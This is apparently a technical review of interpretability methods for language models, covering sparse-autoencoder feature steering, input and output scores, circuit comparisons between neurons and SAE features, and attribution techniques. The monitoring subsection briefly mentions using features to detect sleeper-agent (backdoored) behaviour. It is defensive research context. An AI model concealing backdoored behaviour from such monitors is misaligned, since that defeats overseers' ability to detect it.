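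Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. On a balanced test, a model that always predicted "active" would score 0.67, so even 0.75 is a modest standard. Some features may have seemed uninterpretable because they respond to the images, which GPT-4o didn't see.

Bouzid and colleagues then steered MAIRA-2 with well-described features, adding ten times the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at every token. A language model judged whether each report changed in the intended way and whether anything else changed. For any one feature, at most 11.3% of reports showed only the intended change, and about 35% of reports did not change. One feature, described as "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery", had an F1 of 0.86. Amplifying it rarely added anything about notification but changed other content in more than half of the reports,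 in one case adding a mention of a small collapsed lung.

Among 50 features with an F1 above 0.85, those that were active more often tended to produce more of the intended change (rank correlation 0.40). Bouzid and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has learned common concepts better. It could also be because common findings fit into more reports. Activation frequency did not significantly correlate with the amount of unintended change, so choosing frequent features would not have made steering more precise.

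### Input scores and output scores

An SAE feature can fail to steer the model's output because it mainly represents what the model has read, not what it is about to write. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure these roles separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They apply the model's final normalisation to each feature's decoder direction and compute the dot product of the result with each token's logit vector. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form a list, L, of the tokens the feature would promote if it acted on the logits directly.

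The input score uses up to 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active. In each sentence, the researchers find the token with the highest activation. If T is the set of these tokens,

input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T).

The output score requires an intervention. The researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and record the probability p and rank r of the highest-ranked token in L. They then repeat the run with the feature's activation raised by ten times the largest activation of any SAE feature at that point. With V the size of the vocabulary,

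P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without.

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the factor (1 − r/V) is close to 1 unless every token in L ranks very low. The output score is therefore roughly the rise in the probability of a listed token.

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 randomly chosen features per layer, 2,600 in Gemma-2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

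A feature in layer 8 of the 2B model was most active on forms of the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Moderate amplification did not make the model write "primary". Strong amplification made it repeat "school", as if continuing a text that ended in "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promoted forms of "hair", and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

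The "school" example shows that a feature with a low output score can still have a causal effect. Amplifying the feature changed the text drastically, but it did so through later layers that processed "primary" as part of the input, and the output score counts only effects on the tokens in L.

The input score is similarly limited. A feature that is active on every comma and promotes "and" would score 0, even though its activating texts would make its trigger obvious. Low input scores in late layers therefore show that the activating tokens differ from the promoted ones, but the features may still have clear triggers.

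The few features with high scores on both measures had mixed effects. One had "contact" at the top of its token list, but amplifying it made the model repeat "lenses", a lower entry on the list that often follows "contact". Arad and colleagues checked this pattern using word pairs from web text and found that, for features with high input scores, the generated tokens were unusually likely to occur next to the feature's top token, even when the output score was also high. These features may be less useful for steering, because they seem to make the model write what follows a word instead of the word itself.

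### Does the output score find features that steer?

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score on their own steering task. They generated up to 20 tokens after each of 50 neutral openings and counted the tokens from L in each text. Without a filter, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference. Selecting late layers does not fully explain the gain, because unfiltered features from late layers averaged only about 0.8.

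This test is partly circular because the output score measures whether amplifying a feature makes tokens in L more probable after one prompt, and the steering test counts the same tokens after other prompts. The steering test shows that the effect extends to new prompts and longer texts, but not that the text is about the intended concept.

AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is more independent. It pairs SAE features from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B with written concepts. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on concept inclusion, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three average ratings, so one low average pulls it down. For example, averages of 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.0.

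Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE experiment and took the results for other methods from the AxBench paper. ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples, and LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of extra weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, published AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
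| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, published | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered results with the published SAE scores. Their strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31 relative to their own unfiltered results. At layer 31, most of the difference from the published score existed before any filtering. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable rater might explain this.

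The filter also drops a concept from the average if its paired SAE feature has a low output score, while the published scores for other methods include those concepts. If the remaining concepts are easier to steer towards, the comparison favours SAEs. A fair test would score every method on the remaining concepts. The results at layer 20 also fall from 0.373 to 0.338 before rising to 0.546, so the last figure may depend on relatively few features.

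Filtered SAE features scored higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and reached 87% of its score at layer 20. (The paper's figure of 90.7% of the best comparable method matches a comparison with LoRA's score, not ReFT-r1's.) Prompting scored about twice as high as the best SAE result at either layer. The output score therefore seems useful for choosing among SAE features, but these results give no reason to prefer SAE steering when a prompt would work.

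### Describing a feature from its weights

The token list L comes from a feature's decoder direction and requires no activating texts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, extend this approach to four descriptions of each feature:

- the input tokens whose embeddings align with its encoder direction eᵢ;
- the output tokens that its decoder direction dᵢ promotes;
- its effect on what a token searches for in the next attention layer (the query);
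- its effect on how strongly later tokens attend to that token (the key).

They call a feature "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and embedding and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. When they used output tokens, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2 2B and 9B and a fifth of those in Llama-3.1-8B were semantic. These shares depend heavily on the cut-offs. For Gemma-2 9B, the share ranged from 51% with looser cut-offs to 10% with stricter ones.

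In Gemma, semantic features were common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama, features in the earliest layers almost never promoted a coherent set of output tokens, but many matched a coherent set of input tokens. Gemma uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to compute output logits, while Llama uses separate ones. An early Gemma feature for "primary" can therefore have "primary" on its output list simply because it represents the current input token. Arad and colleagues tested their input score only on Gemma models. In Llama's early layers, the score might be near zero even for features with obvious triggers, because L contains only output tokens.

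Neither token list can show an effect on attention. Let qᵢ and kⱼ be the projections of the decoder directions of features i and j onto one head's query and key weights, and D the number of dimensions in each. Leaving normalisation aside, if feature i is active at one position and feature j at an earlier one, they jointly add

zᵢ zⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √D

to the head's attention score for that earlier position. Suppose (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√D is 0.25 and the activations are 2 and 4. The pair adds 2 to the score, which multiplies the weight on the earlier position by about 7 relative to the others. If feature j is inactive, the pair adds nothing. The same feature i can therefore make the model look up different information in different texts, without promoting any particular token itself.

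To find features with a narrow effect on attention, Liu and Deng simulated all the features in a dictionary competing for it. They called a feature a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its simulated attention went to ten others. On average, 54% of features in Gemma-2 9B and 10% in Llama qualified. The gap may not reflect a difference between the models, because Llama's dictionary is twice as large, which makes the simulation stricter. In most layers of Gemma, features without a coherent token list tended to have stronger attention effects than semantic ones. A researcher who kept only features with readable token lists could therefore discard many that direct attention.

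They checked these predictions by ablating features on the texts that activated them most. For semantic features, ablation changed the logit of the feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with at most 0.13 for non-semantic features active at the same position. In 93% to 100% of pairs, ablating a query specialist changed the attention pattern in the predicted head more than ablating a comparison feature did.

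These comparisons probably exaggerate the difference. Liu and Deng matched features by the length of dᵢ, but ablation removes zᵢdᵢ. They tested each selected feature at its peak activation, while the comparison feature only had to be active at that position. The selected features may have had much larger effects partly because ablating them removed a larger vector. Matching on the length of zᵢdᵢ would correct this. The attention experiments measured changes in attention, not in the model's prediction, so they do not show how much the query specialists affect the output.

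### The same feature in different contexts

Ablating an SAE feature always removes the same direction from the residual stream, scaled by the feature's activation. The effect on the logits can still vary because later layers also respond to the rest of the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, using three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 features each.

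They ablated one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts where it was active. For each context c, they recorded Δ_c, the resulting change in the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary. One of their measures of consistency is

average of cos(Δ_c, Δ_c′) over all pairs of different contexts c and c′.

A value of 1 means that ablation always shifts the logits in the same direction. A value near 0 could mean that the shifts are unrelated or that half are the reverse of the other half, so further tests check for opposite directions, separate clusters and patterns that combine a few directions.

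Hoang and colleagues compared "value-like" features, selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in, with "pointer-like" features, selected because they were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They treat translation, one of the four tasks used to select the pointer-like features, as a mixed case because it also depends on stored vocabulary.

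Few features of either kind had one consistent effect: 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, and 3 of the 239 pointer-like selections (some features were selected for more than one task). Effects that combined a few directions were more common among value-like features, at 14% to 36% depending on the SAE. Among pointer-like features, 159 fitted none of the patterns, and 74 had effects too spread out to summarise in a few directions.

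Some of the pointer-like features clearly contributed to the model's performance. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to groups of words, and the model had to give the right label for a new list. Ablating nine features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating random sets of nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average. A feature that helps the model copy a word should raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the logits should vary. Its activating texts could correctly show that it is active during copying even if a list of the tokens it promotes is useless.

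Sun and colleagues found a similar result when they steered Gemma with context-binding features, using the 11 pairs for which steering had worked best. A language model judged which feature each continuation matched by looking at passages on which the features had been active. Its judgements were unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Descriptions based on many texts would therefore have done little to help predict the effect of steering in any one of them.

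The low number of consistent effects doesn't prove that steering with a single feature rarely works. Hoang and colleagues removed a feature at its natural strength, whereas steering often adds several times that amount, and this larger change might overwhelm differences between contexts. They also studied only one layer, halfway through a small model. Arad and colleagues found high output scores mainly in late layers, where fewer computations remain that can alter a feature's effect.

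### Monitoring, steering and explanation

A feature used for monitoring doesn't need to affect the output, as with the sleeper-agent detector, so activating examples are the right kind of evidence. But the most strongly activating texts cannot show which relevant texts the feature misses. For instance, Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" feature was inactive on the French equivalent. In the radiology study, descriptions tended to be too broad, so a feature was often inactive on texts that fitted its description, and a monitor that relied on that description would miss them. Researchers should therefore measure false alarms and misses on labelled text of the kind the monitor will process.

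Steering requires evidence about a feature's effect on the output. Screening candidates by output score takes little compute, because it needs only one additional run per feature on a short prompt. The features that pass still need to be tested on the prompts they are intended for. These tests need to count unintended changes and compare steering with simply asking the model for the desired text.

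To explain a prediction by a feature, a researcher needs evidence about both what activates the feature and how it affects the output. Suppose a researcher thinks a model predicted "lenses" after "contact" because of the feature in Arad and colleagues' example. Activating texts can show that the feature responds to "contact", but the researcher also needs to show that ablating it on this prompt lowers the logit of "lenses" relative to a plausible alternative such as "details". If the prompt is about opticians, the model may have relied on other words, and the ablation could have little effect even though the feature is active.

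## Are neurons or SAE features the better unit for causal explanation?

A model's prediction usually depends on many units at once, so researchers explain it by looking for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that accounts for the behaviour. If SAE features gave smaller and more readable circuits than neurons do, that would be a strong argument for using them, even if the effect of a single feature varies with context.

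### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made this case with Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so they added the missing part back and wrote each vector h exactly as

h = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + constant + ε,

where ε is the SAE error. Because the sum is exact, inserting it into the model changes nothing. They could then treat every SAE feature and every error vector as a node, estimate its effect with integrated gradients and keep the nodes above a threshold.

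Their test was subject-verb agreement. Each prompt has a partner in which the verb's subject changes between singular and plural.

| Structure | Prompt and verb | Partner and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents … are | The parent … is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers … like | The athlete that the manager … likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like … does | The athletes that the managers like … do |
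| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars … have | The secretary near the cars … has |

Fewer than 100 nodes in the SAE circuit accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Ablating a few of the SAE nodes removed the model's ability to do the task, but hundreds of neurons had to be ablated to get the same result. Human raters also found the SAE features significantly easier to interpret.

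Marks and colleagues manually examined an 86-node circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. Some SAE features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the clause and help carry the subject's number past it. The mechanism is readable, but the 86 nodes accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

The features also helped edit a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses. In its training data, gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, its answers matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4%. A person then read the descriptions of the SAE features in its circuit and ablated those irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. The best-case comparison with neurons reached 75.5% accuracy on profession and 73.2% agreement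 with gender.

However, Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of the vectors they studied as a neuron, including coordinates of MLP outputs after the down-projection, so these were not MLP neurons in the usual sense.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, a model more than 100 times larger. For each agreement structure, they used 300 prompt pairs to find circuits and 40 other pairs to test them. They ranked the units by attribution score. Then, for many values of k, they kept the top k units and replaced the activation of every other candidate unit with its mean.

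Let m be the average logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb. M is the whole model, C the circuit with all other candidates ablated, C̄ the reverse (only the circuit ablated), and ∅ the model with every candidate ablated. The two scores are

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the whole model and 1 with every candidate ablated. If the difference is 4.6 with only the circuit left intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. If it is 1.4 with only the circuit ablated, the completeness is 0.1.

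Faithfulness and completeness are both needed because neurons can be redundant. If either of two groups of neurons can do the task, a circuit with one group can be fully faithful, but completeness stays near 1 when that circuit is ablated because the other group can still do the task. A circuit can also have a faithfulness of 1 and still omit neurons that affect the output. If it leaves out one neuron that adds 2 to the logit difference and another that subtracts 2, it may score the same as a circuit with both.

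### Measuring neurons before the down-projection

Arora and colleagues made two changes. The first, measuring MLP activations before the down-projection, produced the hundredfold reduction in circuit size mentioned earlier.

The way the MLP computes its output makes this reduction plausible. Each neuron's output vector in this model has 4,096 coordinates. Keeping a neuron takes one node when the candidates are activations, but when they are output coordinates, its contribution is spread over thousands of nodes, each of which also contains contributions from the layer's other 14,335 neurons. Arora and colleagues also point to the nonlinearity, which acts on single neurons but not on single output coordinates.

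With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. Switching to RelP, a different attribution method, closed the gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. A circuit of about 200 neurons then had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This count treats a neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so the circuit may contain fewer distinct neurons. The model has about 459,000 in total.

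The search for a neuron circuit leaves out attention, which keeps running during the test, so the 200 neurons are only the MLP part of the mechanism. In two Gemma-2 models, neurons again needed about 100 times fewer nodes than MLP outputs and came close to SAE features. These results suggest that neurons and SAE features work about equally well on this task.

### How RelP works

Relevance patching (RelP), like attribution patching, multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two prompts by a gradient. Unlike attribution patching, it computes that gradient by replacing each nonlinear step in the backward pass with a simpler one that gives the same value on this prompt. The forward pass is unchanged.

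| Step | Forward pass | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x / ρ | treat ρ as a constant |
| SiLU nonlinearity | x × s(x), with s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | treat s(x) as a constant |
| Attention | weighted sum of vectors from earlier tokens | treat the weights as constants |
| Gated MLP | product of two projections | halve the gradient |

RelP can help with activation functions such as SiLU, which multiplies x by its sigmoid, s(x). SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 near x = −1.28. The slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient through SiLU assigns zero attribution to whatever produced x. RelP treats s(x) as a constant, 0.22, and so attributes the full output, −1.28 × 0.22 ≈ −0.28, to x.

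The halving prevents double counting. Suppose a gated neuron has s = 0.88 and projections of 2 and 3, so its activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each projection by its gradient gives two scores of 5.28, which sum to 10.56, twice the correct total. Halving each score brings the sum back to 5.28, and the scores then add up to the same total from layer to layer.

Holding attention weights constant is a limitation because neurons get no credit for changing where a head attends. This would exclude neurons that matter only for that reason, such as any that act like the "query specialists" among SAE features. But Arora and colleagues tested the final circuits in the original model, where missing such neurons should have reduced faithfulness. The omission evidently did little harm on these sentences.

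*RelP* (2025) compared the RelP method with attribution patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models. RelP agreed more closely with exact activation patching, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. Its advantage was smaller on a benchmark that Arora and colleagues used for circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs, where RelP and the best version of attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08.

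### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had studied this task with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it learns to compute an MLP's output from the MLP's input. A cross-layer transcoder does this for several layers together.

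For the Dallas question, RelP found 257 neurons with high scores. The researchers used automatic descriptions to pick 23 of them and sort them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in another model.

The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another state. The "state" group did not change the top answer, although its descriptions fitted the task as well as those of the other groups.

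One especially influential neuron, in layer 23, was described as representing the word "is" in statements about state capitals. For most of the 50 questions in the dataset, changing this neuron's activation to between zero and twice its normal value could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the neuron helps with the step from state to capital, and that the model has already worked out the state.

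The evidence for the groups is weaker. The researchers chose the neurons by their descriptions and used a separate multiplier for each group. A multiplier of −4 flips the sign of a neuron's activation and makes it four times as large, which may put the model in a state it never reaches on real text. Steering random groups from the same 257 neurons with the same range of multipliers would show how often such changes produce a plausible answer by chance.

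### A small circuit may still be unreadable

The Dallas account covers 23 of 257 neurons, or 9%. The researchers had also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset. They reasoned that these neurons carry no task-specific information. But an always-active neuron can still affect the output, like neuron C in the earlier toy model, so leaving it out makes the circuit easier to read but the explanation less complete.

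Another problem is that a neuron's description may not reveal its role in a particular task. In a separate test on 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the sum. One neuron's scores separated sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, but its description mentioned only the word "and" before lists. That description may be correct about the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, but it wouldn't help someone understand how the model adds.

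The connections between neurons are even harder to interpret than the neurons. When the researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons for agreement and removed connections instead of neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the neurons need better grouping and descriptions.

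Subject-verb agreement is also an unusually narrow task. The model only has to carry one piece of information, whether the subject is singular or plural, between known positions and choose between two known verbs. Mean ablation preserves everything the sentences share, so the 200 neurons need not account for how the model predicts that a verb comes next. Neuron circuits remained relatively small when the researchers computed attribution scores without partner prompts, but the sentences still came from the same templates.

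### Error, splitting and absorption

Arora and colleagues argue that neurons are more faithful because they leave no error. The sum of aⱼvⱼ over all neurons, plus any constant term, is exactly the MLP's output. In Pythia-70M, SAE errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance, depending on the layer and component. Removing the residual-stream errors severely damaged the model's performance on agreement, while removing the MLP and attention errors did less damage.

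The errors also distort comparisons of circuit size, because an error node counts as one node even though it is a whole uninterpreted vector. Marks and colleagues recognised that this biased the comparison against neurons, so they also plotted results without the error nodes. Those results are more relevant to anyone who wants an explanation and not just a small circuit.

SAE features are subject to splitting and absorption. In splitting, one concept is spread across several features. If one feature is active for Texas in addresses and another for Texas in sports reports, neither has the full effect of "Texas", and a threshold on attribution scores may exclude both. In absorption, a feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, as when the feature for words starting with S was inactive on "short". A circuit for a prompt containing "short" would omit that feature, even if the model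 used the word's first letter.

New evidence suggests that such problems are common among the SAE features with the largest activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested more than 600 SAEs. They defined the dominance of feature i on a token as its share of all SAE activation there,

zᵢ / Σⱼ zⱼ,

and divided each dictionary into quarters by average dominance. To measure interpretability, they gave a language model a feature's description and three texts, and asked it to rank the texts by the feature's activation. Guessing would produce the right order one time in six. Accuracy averaged 61.8% for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest.

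This gap was small and varied with the type of SAE. It was 5.1 points for top-k SAEs and 1.1 points for standard ReLU SAEs, the type that Marks and colleagues trained. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no significant deficit, perhaps because more of their features were active at once.

The evidence of redundancy is more worrying for circuits. Zhang and Wang called two SAE features redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. Some pairs were active in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature was active mostly on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times in the sample and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Adding either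 feature's direction to the model raised the logit of the same test token, on average by 0.56 for the first and 0.61 for the second.

If two features have the same effect but activate in different contexts, a circuit averaged over many prompts would attribute part of the effect to each. A circuit for a single prompt would include only the feature active on that prompt, and the feature's description would emphasise the context rather than the shared effect.

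Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance is an activation statistic and does not measure causal effect. They also did not run the same tests on neurons, so their results weaken the case for SAEs without showing that neurons are better.

### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* offers a more direct comparison. Across 13 public transcoders, it found many features whose input and output directions closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, these matching features made up a minority of the dictionary but around half or more of all feature activations. They also tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random initialization, while the other features varied more. Matching features were much rarer in early layers.

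The researchers then kept only the MLP's most active neurons at each token and trained a linear correction for the output. The resulting predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore have little influence on predictions. But the researchers trained the correction partly to match the original model's predictions, an advantage transcoders usually lack.

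Transcoder features matched specific phrases better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each unit most. That text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when the researchers used only the highest activations, but clearly less interpretable when they sampled the full range. A neuron's description may therefore be accurate near its peak activation but wrong at the moderate activation it has in a particular circuit.

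### Activation ranges and earlier neurons

One response is to keep the neuron as the unit but explain only part of its activation range. Haider and colleagues assign each concept a range around its mean activation and intervene only on activations within that range. If a concept has a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a width setting of 2, its range is 3 to 5, so the intervention changes an activation of 4.2 but not one of 1.5. Compared with masking whole neurons, this reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, and by up to 14 in a Llama model.

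A narrower edit changes fewer activations, so some reduction in side effects is expected. The comparison is most informative when both edits suppress the target concept equally. The method also needs labelled examples of each concept. In the study, the activations of hidden-state components were roughly normally distributed for a given concept. Rarely active MLP neurons have very different distributions, so the ranges may work less well for them.

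Another approach is to explain a neuron by what activates it inside the model. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, scored how much each earlier neuron or attention dimension influences a given MLP neuron. If component s has the output vector vₛ and an activation cₛ (after dividing by the normalisation factor), its relevance to neuron j is

(wⱼ · vₛ)² × variance of cₛ.

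This is the variance of the component's direct contribution to neuron j's input, so it combines an activation statistic with the model's weights. Ranking components by activation variance alone preserved the neuron's behaviour much less well than ranking them by the full score, but ranking them by the weights alone worked nearly as well as the full score in three of the five models.

To test the scores, Knittel and Pfister kept the highest-ranked components and set the direct contributions of the others to their means. When they kept 5%, the result still distinguished a neuron's active tokens from its inactive ones with an AUC above 0.9 in most layers. When they applied the method to every MLP layer at once, the model's perplexity stayed largely unchanged at moderate settings, but the method's advantage over simple pruning shrank when they kept too few components. This threshold ranged from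 5–10% of components in the two smallest GPT-2 models to 15–25% in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Five per cent can still be a large number of components. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has over 40,000 earlier neurons and attention dimensions, so 5% is more than 2,000. Fewer will be active on any one token, which makes a single prediction easier to explain. The experiments covered models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and tested whether the selected components are sufficient, but not whether they are necessary.

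### A test on open-ended behaviour

The closest example so far to an open-ended comparison is a neuron circuit for expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B, also from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. The researchers used a language model to keep only neurons whose descriptions related to apology or distress. The circuit shows that relevant neurons exist, but because the researchers selected them by description, it is poor evidence that these neurons account for the behaviour.

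A better comparison would use one model and several behaviours that don't follow a fixed template, such as apologising after criticism or agreeing with a user's mistaken claim. The researchers would collect varied conversations, find circuits on half of them and test the circuits on the rest. They would measure the log probability of complete responses that show the behaviour minus that of responses that don't. They would compare MLP neurons, SAE features for the outputs of the same MLPs, and transcoder features. They should use the same attribution method and ablation for all three, and report the results with and without error nodes.

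They would also need to test whether the circuits are readable. A person or language model would see only the descriptions and connections in a circuit, then predict how ablating particular units would change the response to a new conversation. The test would compare the accuracy of these predictions between equally faithful circuits.

If neurons did as well as SAE features, there would be little reason to train SAEs for this purpose. If SAE features gave better predictions even without error nodes, training SAEs would be justified. If they were better only with error nodes, the SAE circuit would depend on components that nobody can interpret. The answer could also differ by depth. Neurons might be enough in late layers, while learned features might be more useful in early ones, where few transcoder features match a neuron.

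## Combining the methods in one study

No single method shows what activates a unit, how the unit affects the output, and whether other units would have had the same effect, so researchers combine several methods. A full study would have seven steps.

| Step | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Fix the behaviour, the prompts and the metric | The researcher decides what counts as an effect before seeing any results |
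| Screen units by activation statistics | One pass over the data cuts hundreds of thousands of units to a shortlist |
| Patch whole layers and token positions | The results locate the information that distinguishes two prompts |
| Decompose the activation there into neurons or SAE features | Each candidate has a trigger that a person can read |
| Ablate and patch the candidates | The results show whether the output depends on them |
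| Repeat the edit on random units from the same layer | A similar effect would mean that the candidates are nothing special |
| Repeat the tests on new prompts | A different result would mean that the explanation covers only one template |

Researchers screen units early because screening takes little compute, but they may miss a causally important unit if it scores too low to reach the ablation step. They can reduce this risk by patching first and then testing every unit at the location that patching identifies.

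Activation statistics are useful again just before the ablation, to check that each candidate is active on the test prompts. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched 22 known features to the most similar directions in two SAEs and ablated the matches. In the worse SAE, 17 of the 22 ablations had exactly zero effect. None of those 17 SAE features was active on any of 500 inputs that contained the known feature, so there was nothing to remove. One of them had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its known feature, high enough to count as a successful match in the study.

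### An early test of descriptions by activation and intervention

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested one set of neuron descriptions with both methods. GPT-4 had written descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The study sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions with a simulator score of at least 0.8.

To test the descriptions against activations, the researchers had a language model write phrases that fitted each description and searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases written to fit their descriptions, but only 50% of the text that activated the neurons fitted those descriptions. The average F1 score was 0.56. One neuron, described as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active on words for major changes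 as on words for minor ones.

A description with such errors could still get a high simulator score, because the score came from only ten texts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as active on "2000 and 2001". Random text rarely contains "2001", so the description would usually get a perfect score.

For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues chose tasks that depend on the described concept. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a group of neurons represents the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ranked neurons by the score of a relevant description, by how strongly their activation correlated with the relevant tokens, and at random, then patched between 1% and 100% of the neurons in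 each ranking.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as random ones, while neurons chosen by correlation had far more. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task.

An activation statistic therefore predicted causal effects when descriptions based on activations did not. One likely reason is that the researchers computed the correlation on the task's own inputs, while GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from general text. This gave the correlation an advantage, but any researcher who chooses the task before screening units has the same advantage.

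### From a patched head to SAE features

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) applies most of the sequence to GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The experiments took about 20 minutes on a CPU. The prompts combined 16 names, 7 places and 7 objects. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.73, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit on every prompt.

Munigety stated seven hypotheses in advance. The one about causal effects said the features could be necessary, contribute, or have no effect, so no result could have contradicted it. Predicting the size of the effect would have been a better test.

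For patching, Munigety used 30 pairs of prompts with the same structure but different names. The effect of patching the residual stream reached the final token by layers 10 and 11. Patching attention head 9 in layer 9 (head 9.9) recovered 102% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Heads 9.6 and 10.0 recovered 32% and 11%, and head 10.7 had a score of −0.54. Munigety calls head 10.7 a backup head, but a negative score means that it works against the correct name, as two heads did in the original study of the task.

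A recovery of 1.02 shows that head 9.9's output was enough to restore the answer for this contrast, but the head may have relied on other components to find that answer.

Munigety then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the residual stream at layer 9, using the final token of 2,000 task prompts. Each of the 16 names had at least one feature with a mean activation of 30 or more when the name was the indirect object and 7 or less when it was the subject. The training prompts varied little except in their names, places, objects and word order, so an SAE trained on them would probably contain features for names. An SAE trained on general text might have split the same information into different features.

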